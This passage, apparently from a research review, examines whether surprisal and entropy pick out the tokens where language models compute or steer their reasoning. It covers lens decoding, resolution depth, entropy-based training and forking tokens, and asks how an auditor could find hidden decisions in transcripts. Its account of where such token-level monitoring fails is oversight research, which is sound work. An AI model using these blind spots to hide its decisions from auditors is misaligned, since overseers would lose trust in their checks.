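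Readers do extra work when they reach a surprising word or afterward, while speakers do much of theirs before saying it. If models resemble speakers, the important computation could happen at an earlier, predictable token. For example, a model can choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it.

The hesitation studies, however, measured how surprising words were to judges or to a language model, not to the speakers who had chosen them. An auditor would normally use the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, and a word that model had planned would have low surprisal. Surprisal computed by a second model, which does not share the plan, would be closer to what these studies measured.

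### Evenness in chains of thought

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, examined whether correct chains of thought spread information more evenly than incorrect ones. They split each chain into steps at blank lines and gave each step an information density. Despite the name of the hypothesis, this was not the surprisal of the tokens in the step but their average entropy:

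IDᵢ = (1/Mᵢ) Σ Hₜ

Here Mᵢ is the number of tokens in step i, and Hₜ is the entropy of the distribution for token t. Gwak and colleagues also tried average log-probability, which is average surprisal with the sign reversed. Entropy better separated the more accurate chains from the less accurate ones.

They measured evenness in two ways. For global evenness, across the whole chain, they rescaled the densities to run from 0 to 1 and took their variance, so a high variance means an uneven chain. For local evenness, between neighbouring steps, they counted sudden jumps, meaning changes more than three standard deviations from the average change.

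The experiments used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each problem, a model wrote five solutions, and the researchers picked one by its evenness and checked its answer. These are the accuracies on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition:

| Model | Average solution | Fewest jumps | Most jumps | Highest variance | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
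| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Gwak and colleagues conclude that in good reasoning, information changes smoothly from step to step but is spread unevenly overall. The evidence for smoothness is stronger. Across four mathematics benchmarks and three models, solutions with the fewest jumps beat those with the most in 10 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other two. Solutions with high variance beat those with low variance in only 7 of the 12. Both patterns held in all six comparisons on science and law-school admission questions. Many of the differences are small, and for Qwen3-8B the variance gap in the table amounts to about one problem.

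The results also depend on what counts as a step. When the researchers divided the text at words such as "But" and "Wait", low variance did better than high variance in four of nine comparisons (both DeepSeek models on AIME and on HMMT, another mathematics competition) and tied in one. When they used fixed windows of 2,048 tokens, the solutions with the fewest and the most jumps had identical accuracy in all nine. This is probably because a solution needs at least 12 windows, or over 22,000 tokens, before any change can be more than three standard deviations from the average.

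*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), a shorter paper by the same three researchers, covers only Qwen3-8B and three mathematics benchmarks. On AIME, high-variance solutions were right 72.2% of the time and low-variance ones 64.4%. The two papers share a method, and their average accuracies for Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks agree to two decimal places, so they look like versions of one study and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. They differ on why evenness should matter. The shorter paper defines effort as a plain sum of surprisals, which evenness doesn't affect, while the full paper raises each surprisal to a power above 1.

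Gwak and colleagues suggest that models reason unevenly because, unlike human speakers, they have no listener. To test this, they asked two models to explain their reasoning to a listener. Sudden jumps became 18 to 29% less common, but variance rose by 6 to 11%, so the chains became less even overall. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation. Accuracy also fell by about four percentage points, even though both measures had moved in the direction associated with correct answers. With only 30 problems, this drop could be chance, but the result gives no reason to think that a smoother chain causes better reasoning.

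### Is a spike a sign of trouble?

On average, incorrect solutions to the AIME problems had a flat, noisy entropy curve with occasional sharp spikes. The curve for correct solutions fluctuated at first, then settled and fell towards zero near the answer. This suggests that a late spike is more worrying than an early one, since an early spike may just mean that the model is trying out ideas.

Individual entropy spikes were much less informative. Gwak and colleagues read steps whose entropy was more than two standard deviations above the chain's average, and could not reliably tell from them whether the solution was correct. Words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" were sometimes more common in correct solutions. High entropy can mean useful exploration or confusion, and low entropy can mean that the model is right or that it committed too early to a wrong idea. An auditor who treated every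 spike as a warning would flag a lot of good reasoning and miss confident mistakes.

These experiments also provide little evidence about single tokens, because they average surprisal and entropy over each step. In a step of 100 tokens, a token with a probability of 1% adds only 0.046 nats to the average surprisal, and it may add almost nothing to the average entropy. The experiments measured whether answers were correct, not whether the model was deceiving anyone.

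### When people expect the unexpected

A normally predictable word can be harder to read when the context leads readers to expect something unusual. If a story introduces Mary as a surprising person and then has her dig a hole, readers find it easier to read that she used a fork than that she used a shovel, although the difference appears mostly at the end of the sentence. Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, used material from earlier reading experiments to test whether language models reproduce this reversal.

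None of their nine models did. The models gave "fork" a higher probability when Mary was called surprising than when she was called boring, but "shovel" remained the more probable word. This held in all four kinds of context the researchers tried, including dreams and text-message conversations. Reasoning models did better when asked to rate how well the unusual word fitted. Their ratings showed the human pattern in three of the four contexts, most strongly where the text said outright that Mary was surprising. Liu and colleagues conclude that this sensitivity to context comes from reasoning about the sentence afterwards, not from the models' predictions.

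The failure occurs because there are many strange ways to dig a hole. A model might give "shovel" a probability of 30% and split the other 70% equally among 100 odd tools. An odd tool is then more likely than a shovel, but each odd tool, such as "fork", has a surprisal of 5.0 nats, compared with 1.2 for "shovel".

An auditor ranking tokens by surprisal would flag "fork", even though a word like it was expected at that point in the story. Comparing surprisal with entropy would help. The entropy in this example is 3.8 nats, so "fork" is only 1.1 nats more surprising than the average token drawn from that distribution. If a token had a probability of 1% where the model gave another token 97%, its surprisal would be similar but would exceed the entropy by 4.4 nats. That token is a much better candidate for a closer look, because it departs from a confident prediction.

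## Do language models compute more at unpredictable tokens?

The hypothesis claims that models revise their predictions through more layers at unpredictable tokens. Of its four claims, this one is the closest to the human findings. Since a standard transformer does the same arithmetic at every token, researchers test the claim by decoding a provisional prediction after each layer and checking how late it stops changing. Their results support a weak version of the claim. Predictions tend to settle somewhat later at unpredictable tokens, but they also settle late at many predictable ones, and late settling may not mean more computation.

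### Decoding a prediction before the last layer

A transformer ends by multiplying its last activation by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. In a 2020 blog post, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied the same step to activations from earlier layers:

pₗ = softmax(W · norm(hₗ))

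Here hₗ is the activation after layer l, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the unembedding. This technique, the logit lens, gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer l.

The logit lens works poorly in early layers, whose activations may not be in the format that the unembedding decodes. The tuned lens adds a translator for each layer, a matrix and a vector that convert the activation before decoding. Researchers train each translator to make the decoded prediction match the model's final one as closely as possible.

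*Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the logit lens and the tuned lens in a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens. After the first layer, the top guess was the correct next token 3.0% of the time with the logit lens and 9.0% with the tuned lens. After the eighth layer, the figures were 17.0% and 24.6%, and after the last layer both were 39.0%.

The choice of lens can change how deep a computation appears to be. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model predicts "worst" after "best of times". The relevant processing was visible only in layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but from layer 3 with the tuned lens.

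A lens reading, like a probe, shows at most what someone could recover from an activation, not what the model uses. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes this point about the logit lens.

### Resolution depth

Resolution depth, the average depth at which a word's surprisal changes, is the most direct test of the claim about layers. If sᵢ is the word's surprisal after layer i of L, with s₀ the value before the first layer, then:

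D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|, where vᵢ = (i − ½)/L

The weight vᵢ is the midpoint of layer i on a scale from 0 to 1. A change spread evenly over the layers gives a depth of 0.5. Because the formula divides by the total change, the depth shows at which layers the surprisal changed, not how much it changed.

Riccio and Maturo calculated this with the tuned lens for ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. They used 81,957 words from eight English reading-time corpora. Words with higher surprisal tended to resolve later in 79 of the 80 combinations of model and corpus, but the rank correlation was never strong, ranging from −0.10 to 0.44. At 0.44, surprisal accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the order in which words resolve. These are also small, older models processing human text, so the relationship could be different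 in a current model generating its own.

Riccio and Maturo then tested whether late resolution goes with human effort. At equal surprisal, people read late-resolved words and the words after them more slowly, but the effect was small. Adding resolution depth to a statistical model of reading times improved its predictions on new text by 0.26 millinats per word (thousandths of a nat of log-likelihood), compared with 12.05 for adding surprisal to a simpler model and 0.85 for adding entropy to the other controls. The controls included surprisal from whichever earlier layer predicted reading times best. This control matters because surprisal from inner layers often fits reading times better than surprisal from the last layer, as *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (Hayakawa and Saggion, 2026) found in 12 newer models.

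Two checks suggest that the gain comes from the order of the layers in a trained network. When Riccio and Maturo shuffled the layers before computing resolution depth, the gain disappeared (−0.02 millinats). Four untrained networks also showed no gain (−0.03), while trained models decoded the same way had a gain of 0.22. But the check with untrained networks had to use the logit lens, because tuned lenses exist only for trained models. Nearly all the trained models' gain under that lens came from the first layer, and the gain fell to 0.01 when the researchers left out the reading before that layer.

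The result also depends heavily on the corpus. GPT-2's gain fell to 0.02 without OneStop, a set of newspaper articles, and Pythia's fell to 0.07 without Natural Stories, a set of ten edited stories. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight corpora as a sample of all the texts they might have used, the average gain was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to 0.56. Part of the problem is that adding any variable reduces accuracy somewhat in a small corpus. Shuffled depth causes the same reduction, and real depth did better than shuffled depth in seven of the eight corpora, by 0.23 on average (0.03 to 0.44). The order of the layers therefore probably carries some information about human effort, but very little beyond what surprisal provides.

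### Deep-thinking tokens

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, used a different measure on models that write long chains of thought. They call a token a deep-thinking token if the model's prediction stays far from its final form until the last layers. To identify these tokens, they:

1. decode the prediction after every layer with the logit lens;
2. measure how far each layer's prediction is from the final one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which in bits runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no tokens;
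3. find the first layer at which this distance is 0.5 or less;
4. count the token if that layer is at least 85% of the way through the network.

In a 36-layer model, the deep-thinking ratio of a response is the share of its tokens whose prediction first comes within 0.5 of the final prediction at layer 31 or later.

A token can settle late even if it is predictable. If the model ends up certain of a token, the distance falls to 0.5 only when a layer gives that token a probability of about 30%, which may not happen until a late layer. Uncertain predictions can also settle early. If the model ends up evenly split between "big" and "large", an earlier layer that is certain of "big" is only 0.31 from the final prediction, which is close enough to count as settled.

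Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants on four mathematics and science benchmarks, with 25 responses to each question. For each of the 32 combinations, they sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. They did the same for other measures:

| Measure of a response | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
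| Average entropy, sign reversed | 0.571 |
| Average surprisal, sign reversed | 0.527 |
| Number of tokens | −0.594 |

The deep-thinking ratio did better than entropy in 20 of the 32 combinations. Each correlation uses only five points, so it is noisy. Averaging within groups also hides most of the variation between individual responses.

More accurate responses tended to have lower entropy and surprisal but a larger share of late-settling tokens. If late settling happened mainly at unpredictable tokens, responses with more of it should tend to have higher entropy and therefore lower accuracy. The correlations compare whole responses, so they don't rule out a link at individual tokens, but their signs suggest that late settling and unpredictability are different things.

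A sample answer from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, suggests the same. The model's predictions settled in early layers for words such as "and" and "is", and in late layers for tokens after "+" or "=". A model can need many layers to work out a sum and still be nearly certain of the result by the last layer. The result would then have low surprisal, so an auditor ranking tokens by surprisal would skip it.

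The deep-thinking ratio is also sensitive to how researchers define it. For one model on AIME 2025, replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence changed the correlation with accuracy from 0.87 to −0.70. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning level made it more accurate but lowered the ratio. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning spreads the work over more tokens, with less revision at each.

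An answer with a lower ratio of late-settling, or "deep-thinking", tokens can still contain more of them in total. In one pair of answers to the same problem, the correct one had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, while the wrong one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. The wrong answer therefore contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, over five times as many as the correct one.

Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to choose which responses to count when voting on an answer. On AIME 2025, computing the ratio from only the first 50 tokens worked as well as computing it from the whole response (94.7% and 94.0% accuracy). This suggests that the ratio reflects a general property of a response more than it identifies particular tokens.

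### Which kinds of word settle late

The link between surprisal and depth may come partly from the kinds of word involved. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which a model's eventual prediction became its top choice. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" became the top choice around layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives around layer 20.

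One reason is that early layers favour common words at almost every position. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the first layer's top predictions but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of those early predictions. An early layer will therefore sometimes be right about "the" without using the context.

Riccio and Maturo seem to have found the opposite. Among words with similar final surprisal, they compared the fifth that resolved latest with the fifth that resolved earliest. The late group had a larger share of function words (such as determiners, prepositions and conjunctions) in 60 of the 80 combinations of model and corpus. The median share was 55% in the late group and 50% in the early group. Words in the late group were also usually shorter and more common.

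Accounting for surprisal resolves most of the conflict. Function words are usually easy to predict, so comparing word classes partly means comparing predictable words with unpredictable ones. Riccio and Maturo matched words on surprisal to remove this difference. A function word as surprising as a typical noun is unusual. It might be an "and" or "in" that starts a new phrase where the nearby words left several options open. Riccio and Maturo suggest that the model needs the wider context to predict such words and takes in that context in later layers.

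The two studies also measure different things. Suppose that in a four-layer model, the word "in" starts with a surprisal of 4 nats because it is common, stays there for two layers, then falls to 3.5 and 3. A rare noun starts at 12 nats and falls to 8, 5, 4 and 3. Both end at 3 nats, but "in" has a resolution depth of 0.75 and the noun 0.35, because most of the noun's fall came early. Yet "in" could have been the top choice from the first layer, in which case Gupta and colleagues' analysis would count it as early.

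The average function word therefore settles early because it is predictable, but a function word that is as surprising as a noun settles slightly later than the noun. Timing varies even for a single word, as "the" was among the most common words in both the early and the late group. Researchers who find that surprising tokens settle late need to check that the result isn't just a difference between nouns and verbs and other words.

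Gupta and colleagues' analysis of factual answers fits the claim about layers better. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, such as a place name, the first token became the model's top choice around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The later tokens of a name are usually much easier to predict than the first.

### Does late settling mean more computation?

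Late settling is too common to pick out a small set of important tokens. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) measured it with the logit lens in six models. In five of them, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers, so an auditor who read only those tokens would still read most of the transcript. The share ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B.

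A prediction can also settle late without much computation. If a model is almost evenly split between "big" and "large", a tiny adjustment in the last layer can change which one ranks first. Measures based on the top choice will then show late settling at uncertain positions, which could create a correlation between entropy and depth even if the model does no extra computation there. Resolution depth is less affected because it tracks the size of each change in surprisal.

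The lenses can also miss computation that the model stores for later tokens. The tuned lens may be especially likely to miss it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) points out that training this lens to reproduce the model's final prediction biases it towards the eventual output and away from intermediate values.

Lens readings sometimes match how a model behaves. Gupta and colleagues took activations from a model that was judging whether a text was positive or negative, and copied them into the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later ones. The switch happened near the depth where the tuned lens had indicated that the model moves from gathering the options to choosing between them. Depth measured with a lens can therefore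 correspond to a real stage of processing, at least for tasks with a fixed set of answers.

*The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the activation vector as a measure of effort, which doesn't require a lens. In the last quarter of the layers, activations tended to be longer when the final prediction had higher entropy. The rank correlations were between 0.52 and 0.67 in four models, higher than any that Riccio and Maturo found between surprisal and resolution depth. Suppressing tokens with long activations also harmed performance more than suppressing random tokens. This is some of the best evidence that models process uncertain positions differently, but a longer vector takes no more arithmetic to produce than a shorter one.

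Models that can vary their computation offer a more direct test. Moosa and colleagues trained transformers that pass each token through the same block repeatedly and learn when to stop. In an artificial language, one version used more passes at tokens that opened up more possible grammatical analyses (rank correlation 0.67). The pattern disappeared when they added the same mechanism to a language model and tested it on school mathematics questions. Accuracy fell from 46% on the standard questions to 24% and then 6% as they added clauses, but the average number of passes stayed at about 6 out of a possible 8. This experiment compared whole questions, not tokens with different surprisals, but it shows that a model that can use more computation on harder language will not necessarily do so.

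When extra computation helps, which tokens benefit most depends on whether the benefit is measured as an absolute or a percentage drop in surprisal. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a model that runs every token through the same layers six times. Over the six passes, average surprisal fell by 3.39 nats for rare tokens and 1.92 nats for punctuation and similar tokens. But the drop was 42% of initial surprisal for rare tokens, compared with 67% for the punctuation group.

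### How models register surprise

The measures so far concern the prediction of a token. The best evidence that surprise also affects what a model does after reading the token comes from G. and Lindsey. They gave Llama-3.1-70B a fixed context, added one token from somewhere in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and measured the entropy of the following prediction. The change was roughly linear:

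ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

Here S is the surprisal of the added token, H is the entropy before it, and ΔH is the change in entropy afterwards. The slope a was positive, so ΔH increased with the amount by which a token's surprisal exceeded the entropy before it. A rare token in an open-ended passage had less effect than an equally rare one where the model had been confident. This supports comparing surprisal with entropy when looking for unusual tokens.

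The slope was similar for the chat model starting a reply, the chat model reading web pages, and its base model. The constant β was near zero for web pages but strongly negative at the start of a chat reply, so entropy tended to fall early in the reply even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

The model's internal representation of surprise contributes to this effect. Pushing activations towards high surprise raises entropy, and G. and Lindsey found that pushing them towards low surprise in the first 40 of the model's 80 layers lowers it. They don't know how the representation produces these changes.

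A change in uncertainty is still very different from deception or refusal. The ability in the study most relevant to safety was recognising tampering. G. and Lindsey wrote the opening of the model's reply, on a topic the model might not have written about, then asked it whether someone else had written that opening. The model often detected the tampering. They could reverse its answer by replacing the activations it had stored while processing the user's question. Those activations seemed to encode the topic the model would otherwise have written about.

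They then split that replacement into two parts. The part along the directions for surprise and entropy had no effect, while the rest completely reversed the verdict. The replacement also worked when they made it just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to have compared its intention with the text when it had to answer, not when it read the out-of-place words. An auditor who examined only the surprising tokens would probably have missed that comparison.

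### Surprisal thresholds and the model's own text

Training a language model to be a chat assistant makes it much more certain about its own replies. G. and Lindsey measured a model's median entropy at 0.02 nats on such replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. Chat replies are easier to predict than web pages, which explains part of the difference, but authorship also matters. When five models processed answers from all five to the same 20 prompts, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B did not have its lowest entropy on the chat version's answers.

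This effect depends on the model and its training. It was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, it first appeared after training on example replies, and only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between replies extended it to other text, and reinforcement learning increased it further.

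This makes any fixed surprisal threshold unreliable. Suppose an auditor flags every token with a surprisal above 1 nat, meaning a probability below about 37%. Where the entropy is 0.02 nats, the average surprisal of a sampled token is also 0.02 nats. The chance of sampling a token above 1 nat is then at most 2%, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above 0.02. At least half the positions in the model's own replies would have an entropy this low, so the auditor would flag very few of the tokens there.

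This matters most for transcripts of AI agents, which mix the model's own writing with web pages, files and the output of other programs. G. and Lindsey did not test such transcripts, but if outside text has much higher entropy there too, most of the flagged tokens would come from text the model had only read, and an auditor looking for a hidden decision would use most of the position budget on that text. A threshold that worked for one model could also fail for a larger one, or for the same model after more training.

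Ranking tokens separately within each message would avoid some of this, but in the model's own replies, most of the ranking would depend on tiny differences, such as whether a token had a probability of 99.9% or 99.5%. Only the few most surprising tokens would stand out clearly. Surprisal in a model's own writing is necessarily concentrated in those few tokens because the rest of the text is so predictable. That doesn't mean the computation is concentrated there too, and by the depth measures, far more tokens settle late.

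## Do unpredictable tokens decide where a chain of thought goes?

The hypothesis also claims that unpredictable tokens steer the outcome. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence about layers. Most of it comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, and most of it uses entropy rather than surprisal. The model is usually uncertain at the points where a solution could turn out differently, but at most uncertain points the choice of token seems to affect only the wording.

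### The uncertain fifth

Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of tokens in Qwen3-8B's reasoning and found that only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672 nats. Among tokens that occurred more than 100 times, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which connect steps of reasoning or introduce an assumption. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. They concluded that the reasoning takes its direction at high-entropy tokens, which they call forks, and continues in that direction through the low-entropy ones.

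They tested this by changing the temperature separately for tokens with entropy above and below 0.672 nats. On two years of AIME problems, lowering the temperature at high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it at low-entropy tokens. Raising it at high-entropy tokens worked far better than raising it at low-entropy tokens, because the latter could make the model write nonsense.

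The result for lower temperatures is nearly guaranteed, because making a 99.9% token more likely changes almost nothing. The result for higher temperatures shows that predictable tokens matter a great deal if they change. Suppose a model gives the right digit a probability of 99.9% and a wrong one 0.1%. At a temperature of 2, the wrong digit's probability rises to about 3%, so a solution with hundreds of such tokens will almost certainly contain errors.

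The best-known evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the tokens in correct solutions more likely and those in incorrect solutions less likely. Wang and colleagues kept only the updates from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. These are the accuracies in percent, with the average gain over six mathematics benchmarks in the last column:

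| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 0.5 |

The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gained 11.04 points on AIME 2025 and 7.71 on AIME 2024, while the smallest barely changed. Training the smallest model on only the other 80% of tokens made it much worse than training it on all of them. The largest model also did better on a programming benchmark, although it was trained on math problems. Llama-3.1-8B improved too, but Wang and colleagues find that result less convincing because its accuracy was low either way.

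Training barely changed which positions were uncertain. In solutions by the trained 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of the most uncertain fifth of positions were also in the most uncertain fifth for the base model.

### Why training favours uncertain tokens

Even if training can leave out four fifths of a model's tokens without hurting its performance, those tokens may still be important, because the mathematics of training would produce much of this result wherever the important computation happened.

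Let z(v) be the score, or logit, that the model gives token v before softmax. When the model writes token x, training changes the logits along the gradient of ln p(x). For x itself the gradient is 1 − p(x), and for every other token v it is −p(v). Its squared length is therefore:

(1 − p(x))² + Σ p(v)² over v ≠ x = 1 − 2p(x) + Σ p(v)²

The last sum covers every token, including x. The model writes x with probability p(x), so the average value of p(x) is also Σ p(v)². The expected squared length is then:

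1 − 2 Σ p(v)² + Σ p(v)² = 1 − Σ p(v)²

Standard methods score the whole solution and multiply every token's gradient by that score, so the score doesn't affect comparisons between tokens in the same solution.

If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the expected squared gradient is 0.02. When "big" and "large" are equally likely, it is 0.5, or 25 times as much, although the choice doesn't affect the answer. The expected squared gradient never exceeds the entropy, so it is below 0.01 at about half the tokens in Wang and colleagues' sample. Near-certain tokens therefore contribute little to training, even where the model needed most of its layers to settle on them, as seems to happen at some deep-thinking tokens.

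Dropping a token's update also doesn't exclude its position from training. The model predicts later, uncertain tokens by attending to activations at earlier positions, so updates from those uncertain tokens also adjust how the model processes the predictable tokens before them.

This explains why dropping the predictable tokens does little harm, but not why it would help larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that it encourages exploration. Training on the most unpredictable fifth of tokens kept the model's overall entropy higher than training on all tokens did, and the solutions became longer. Exploration could plausibly explain the better training, but we can infer little from that about where the reasoning takes place.

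A better control is to train on a random fifth of the tokens, which *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) does on four mathematics benchmarks. The average score was 34.4 with all tokens, 34.4 with high-entropy tokens and 33.7 with a random fifth, and these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Matching full training with a fifth of the tokens is therefore weak evidence that those tokens are special. The gains in the 32-billion-parameter model are stronger evidence, since a random fifth did not beat full training in this comparison.

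In *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) intervened while a model was writing, without training it. Whenever entropy rose more than four standard deviations above its average over the previous 25 tokens, their program computed a small correction to the model's last activation before the model wrote the token. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 76.7% to 82.7% for Qwen3-32B and from 49.3% to 61.3% for a smaller DeepSeek model. Small changes at a few uncertain tokens can evidently improve the answer. But the main comparison was with uncorrected text, so the result doesn't show that the same corrections at other tokens would have helped less.

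### Resampling a single token

The most direct way to find out whether a token steers the outcome is to replace it and let the model continue. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced a method for doing this at every token. They applied it to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with 30 questions from each. For every question, they:

1. had the model write an answer, always taking the likeliest token;
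2. listed the likely alternatives at each position, meaning up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%;
3. generated 30 continuations from each of these tokens;
4. used a second model to extract the final answers, and calculated how the mix of answers changed from one position to the next.

Bigelow and colleagues then used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in the mix of answers. In one question about films, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common until the 34th token, where the language model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". After that, almost every continuation gave the wrong answer, Mia Sara. They found at least one abrupt change in 63% of puzzles about the last letters of names, 43% of general knowledge questions and 27% of school mathematics problems, but none in a simple task about coin flips.

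Some forks were at tokens that a person would probably ignore, such as spaces and punctuation marks. In one problem about electricity use, both forks were at opening parentheses. At one, the final answer depended on whether the model wrote "(" or "by". An auditor who looked only for words that sound like decisions would miss these forks.

Bigelow and colleagues also checked whether forks were just improbable tokens that had sent the model off course. The correlation between a token's probability and its chance of being a fork was slightly positive but close to zero, so forks were, if anything, a little more common at probable tokens. This result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks, for two reasons.

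First, the model always took the most likely token, so few tokens in the text were surprising. In a physics question, the fork was the digit "9", which had a 54% probability, compared with 29% for "8". The surprisal of "9" was only 0.62 nats. It was a fork because the model could easily have written "8" instead. Entropy takes that alternative into account, but the surprisal of "9" does not.

The other reason is that a predictable token can barely change the probability of any outcome, as Levy's result implies. At a token with a probability of 99%, the answer's probability can move by at most one percentage point, so an apparent fork there must be either very small or an estimation error. Bigelow and colleagues used only 30 continuations per token and gave extra weight to the more probable ones. Their statistical model could also have placed a change a token or two from its true position.

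Surprisal is therefore fairly high wherever the text took a sharp turn, while entropy shows where it could have turned, even if the model stayed on the likelier path. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of choosing one method and a 20% chance of choosing another. If it chooses the first, the surprisal is only 0.22 nats, but the entropy is 0.50. An auditor who wants to know what a model nearly did should rank positions by entropy.

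The risk of a different outcome is also spread more widely than these examples suggest. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance that the model would finish a text without sampling an alternative token that sharply changed the mix of answers. The average chance ranged from 13% to 33% across the seven tasks. A few tokens carried a large risk, but in most texts much of the total came from small risks at many tokens.

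### How much of the steering happens at uncertain tokens

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, give steering a precise definition. At each token, the model has some probability of eventually reaching the correct answer, and that probability depends on which token comes next. The token's forking value is the variance of this probability over the possible next tokens. It is the product of two quantities:

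ν = C × κ, where C = 1 − Σ p(v)²

C is the chance that two independent draws of the next token would differ. It has the same formula as the expected squared gradient. κ, the fork consequence, is half the average squared difference in the probability of success between two draws that do differ. An even choice between a method that always works and one that always fails has a C of 0.5 and a κ of 0.5, so its forking value is 0.25. An even choice between synonyms also has a C of 0.5, but its κ and forking value are both zero.

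The forking values in a chain of thought add up, on average, to V(1 − V), where V is the probability of success at the start. The probability ends at 1 or 0, and its changes at successive tokens are uncorrelated, so the variances of those changes sum to the variance of the result. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the total is 0.25. A single token could account for all of it, or 25 tokens could each move the probability up or down by ten percentage points, so the concentration of steering has to be measured.

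Zhao and colleagues ranked the tokens in each of Qwen3-8B-Base's solutions from highest to lowest entropy. C halved with every 11% of the way down the ranking in correct solutions and every 16% in incorrect ones. These curves put about 71% of the total C in the top fifth of tokens for correct solutions and 60% for incorrect ones, and about 4% and 10% in the bottom half. The consequence κ was roughly constant across the ranking, so the forking values must be distributed much as C is.

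The exception was the top 0.25% of tokens (ten tokens in a 4,000-token solution), where κ was about six times as large. If the curve for correct solutions holds all the way to the top, these tokens account for about 9% of the steering, or 35 times their share of the text. This is probably the best evidence that a very small group of uncertain tokens is unusually important.

Outside that group, a change at an uncertain token had about the same effect on success as a change at a predictable one. Uncertain tokens have more influence because they change more often. Part of this result also follows from the definition, since forking value cannot exceed C/2. A near-certain token therefore cannot count as a fork, however much a different token there would reduce success. This definition is reasonable for an overseer asking what the model might have done if sampled again, but less suitable for one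 asking which tokens the answer depends on.

Zhao and colleagues then used the entropy ranking to weight tokens in training. Their method beat training on all tokens equally by 10.5 points on AIME 2024 and 9.1 on AIME 2025, on the same 8-billion-parameter base model where Wang and colleagues had found almost no gain. One difference is that they ranked tokens within each solution. A ranking across a whole batch can keep most of a long, muddled, high-entropy solution and drop every token of a correct, low-entropy one. This is another reason for an auditor not to apply one entropy threshold to many transcripts.

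### Plans, doubts and calculations

Resampling every token takes a lot of computation. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens per answer, even though their answers were short. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences instead. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and studied one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so 100 continuations per sentence would still take about 30 million tokens for a typical solution.

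An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to stop the model before and after the sentence and make it answer immediately each time. By this measure, calculations mattered most. But a calculation may follow inevitably from a plan the model made much earlier. Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model continue to the end, both with the original sentence in place and from just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. They kept only the replacements that differed in meaning from the original and compared the distributions of final answers with the original sentence and with the replacements.

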